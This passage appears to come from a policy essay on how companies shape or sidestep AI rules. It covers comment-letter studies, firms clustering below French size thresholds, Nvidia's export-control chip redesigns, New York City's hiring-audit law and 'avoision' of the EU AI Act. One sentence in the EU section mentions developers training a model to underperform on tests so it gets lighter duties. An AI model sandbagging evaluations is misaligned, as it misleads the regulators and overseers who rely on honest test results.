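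*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines what companies send to regulators. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. They removed mass campaigns, like the hearing-aid makers' form letters, along with very short comments and a few other kinds of file. They then used language models to find every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

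In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Tran and colleagues had expected companies to have an information advantage. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in their comments alone.

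That is some evidence against Wagner's theory of information capture, but it isn't very strong, because a long comment can take days to answer even if it cites nothing. The study also couldn't measure whether any comment influenced a regulator, because many of the proceedings have not led to rules.

The figures for trade associations may be more relevant to definitions. Associations cited laws and court cases about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to them. If Birch belonged to the same association, Alder would have trouble using it this way and would have to lobby alone or join a group open only to makers of supervised assistants.

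### Firms that stay just below a line

The evidence is much better on how companies respond once a legal threshold exists. French labour law imposed duties on firms with 50 or more employees, including a works council, a safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure their effect.

More than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. The difference should have been slight, because the number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. Researchers can estimate that smooth curve from firms well away from the threshold, then measure how many more firms than expected are just below the threshold and how many fewer are just above it. Garicano and his colleagues estimated that the duties were as costly to firms as a 2.3% tax on wages.

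Later French research suggests that part of this cluster came from firms that under-reported their staff. A regulator would have to consider the same possibility with a compute threshold. If many developers reported training runs just under 10²⁶ operations, some might have stopped early and others might have left operations out of the count.

Nvidia's chips are a clearer case of redesign. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export certain advanced chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had high computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia only had to get below one of the two limits. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

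A year later the government dropped connection speed as a criterion and relied on other measures of performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a performance score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one licensing category began. The H20 had roughly 15% of the computing performance of Nvidia's leading H100 but faster memory, so it was much better suited to running AI models than one would expect from its score. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, though in July it said it would grant licences.

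Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit, she would put export controls on the new chip the next day. In practice, the government took about a year to restrict the A800 and longer to restrict the H20. An agency could react faster if it had authority to judge chips by their usefulness for AI, but companies would find it harder to know which chips they could sell.

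If Birch can redesign its product as quickly as Nvidia did, Alder's advantage may last only a few weeks. But Nvidia could give up connection speed and still have a chip that customers wanted. The French firms had to give up growth, because a firm can't add staff and stay at 49 employees. Birch is closer to the French firms, since its customers are paying for software that works without a clerk.

### New York City's hiring law

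New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare example of an AI law whose effect depends on how much a person takes part in a decision. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to score or recommend candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

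The audit compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. Many employment lawyers treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law doesn't require the employer to act on a low ratio.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 audit reports from all employers, covering 116 audits.

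The definition helps explain why there were so few. The law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 33% of the weight, an interview 34% and a written test 33%, the law doesn't apply, even though the score may determine who gets most of the jobs. The law would apply if the employer raised the score's weight to 35% and lowered the interview's to 32%.

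Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives this as one reason so few employers disclose. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have reasonably concluded that its software falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. Because an outsider can't tell which, *Null Compliance* calls this "null compliance" rather than non-compliance. Nearly all the audits it found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided the law didn't apply to them.

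A 2025 review of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller suggests that at least some employers were breaking the law. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. Some of the difference may be due to how thoroughly each office checked rather than how it interpreted the law, and the potential violations were not proven. The city has since promised more active enforcement.

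If a ban on general AI let developers decide whether their own products were tools, Alder and Birch might both declare their products exempt, and Alder would have gained nothing from its lobbying. Alder would need an inspector to enforce the definition against Birch. A company that wanted to exclude a rival would therefore have reason to support strict enforcement as well as favourable wording.

### Ways to stay outside the EU's AI Act

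*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for ways companies could obey the words of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. It calls this "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". It sorts the methods by whether a company tries to escape the Act altogether, qualify for an exemption, or get into a category with lighter duties. Companies have a reason to look for such methods, because bringing a system into compliance can cost as much as €400,000 by one estimate.

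A company could try to escape the Act by adding what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer. The Act covers systems that have some autonomy, so the company could put a person between the software and the decision and argue that the software only gives advice. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, could leave the risk almost unchanged. The legal argument looks weak, though, because the Act lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system. The argument would be much stronger under a ban that exempted any product with an approve button.

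Companies could also claim exemptions meant for others. A developer might describe commercial work as scientific research, or release a model under an open licence while withholding what people need to use it. It might seek lighter duties by choosing tests on which its model does badly, or by training the model to underperform on them. It could also use distillation to stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

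Most of these are predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing these things in response to the Act, which was still new, so they relied on older examples from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that didn't legally count as modified. Chrysler designed a small passenger vehicle to qualify as a light truck, a category with easier environmental requirements.

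The taxonomy deliberately excludes lobbying, but a footnote contains a relevant example. Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed AI policies that would cover a system only if it was a "controlling" factor in an important decision. That could exempt software that ranks candidates for a human recruiter, while still covering a competitor's software that rejects them by itself. Workday's proposal is closer to Alder's clause than most requests on record. But it would also help every other company that sells advisory software, and there is a reasonable case for stricter rules when no person makes the decision.

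### Telling a redesign from a rewritten line

Most of the measurements concern companies that change a product to fit a rule, as Nvidia did, because researchers can count the firms or products on each side of a published threshold. Alder wants to change the rule to fit its product, and there is no comparable count of attempts to move a threshold so that it excludes a rival.

If a product sits just below a legal limit, its maker may have redesigned it to fit or persuaded officials to set the limit there. Dates help to distinguish redesign from lobbying. Nvidia's A800 appeared after the export rule, so Nvidia must have responded to the limit. If a product was already on sale when officials chose a limit slightly above it, researchers should look at who proposed the number.

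Several kinds of study could detect the exclusion of rivals more directly:

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take a random sample of definitions and record every request to change them | how often requests that burden rivals succeed | misses private requests |
| Compare drafts from before and after companies met officials | whether a company's words entered the text | officials may have planned the change already |
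| Compare states that adopted different wording | whether rivals left the market or stayed away | the states may differ in other ways |
| Track share prices on the day new wording becomes public | whether investors expect it to help one company and hurt another | most start-ups have no share price |

The random sample of rules is the most important part, because it would include the failed attempts that case histories leave out. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, already provides part of the method. It uses text analysis to identify groups of organisations that lobby together, and people then code a random sample of rules for whether each group got what it wanted. A study of how companies use definitions against competitors would also list competing products and record which ones each proposed definition would have covered.

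Researchers would also need to compare how often legislators adopt requests that would exclude a rival with how often they adopt requests that would help the whole industry. If legislators adopted 10% of the first kind and 30% of the second, exclusion would look like a poor tactic, even if some attempts had succeeded spectacularly. If the two rates were equal, legislators might not be noticing which requests hurt competitors.

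Haeder and Yackee compared the drafts of rules that agencies sent to the White House with the final versions. The same comparison could help researchers judge whether a company's lobbying led an agency to add a phrase to a rule. If the phrase was missing from the draft and appeared after the company had lobbied, there would be fewer other explanations. Officials could still have taken the phrase from someone else, so researchers would have to check other comments and older statutes for the same words.

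There are too few bans on general AI to study systematically, but American states consider hundreds of other AI bills a year, and drafters often copy definitions from one another. Researchers could follow a phrase such as "without human approval" from bill to bill, record who asked legislators to add or remove it, and check which products it covered in each bill. They could start with the bills that died in committee, since journalists are least likely to have written about those.
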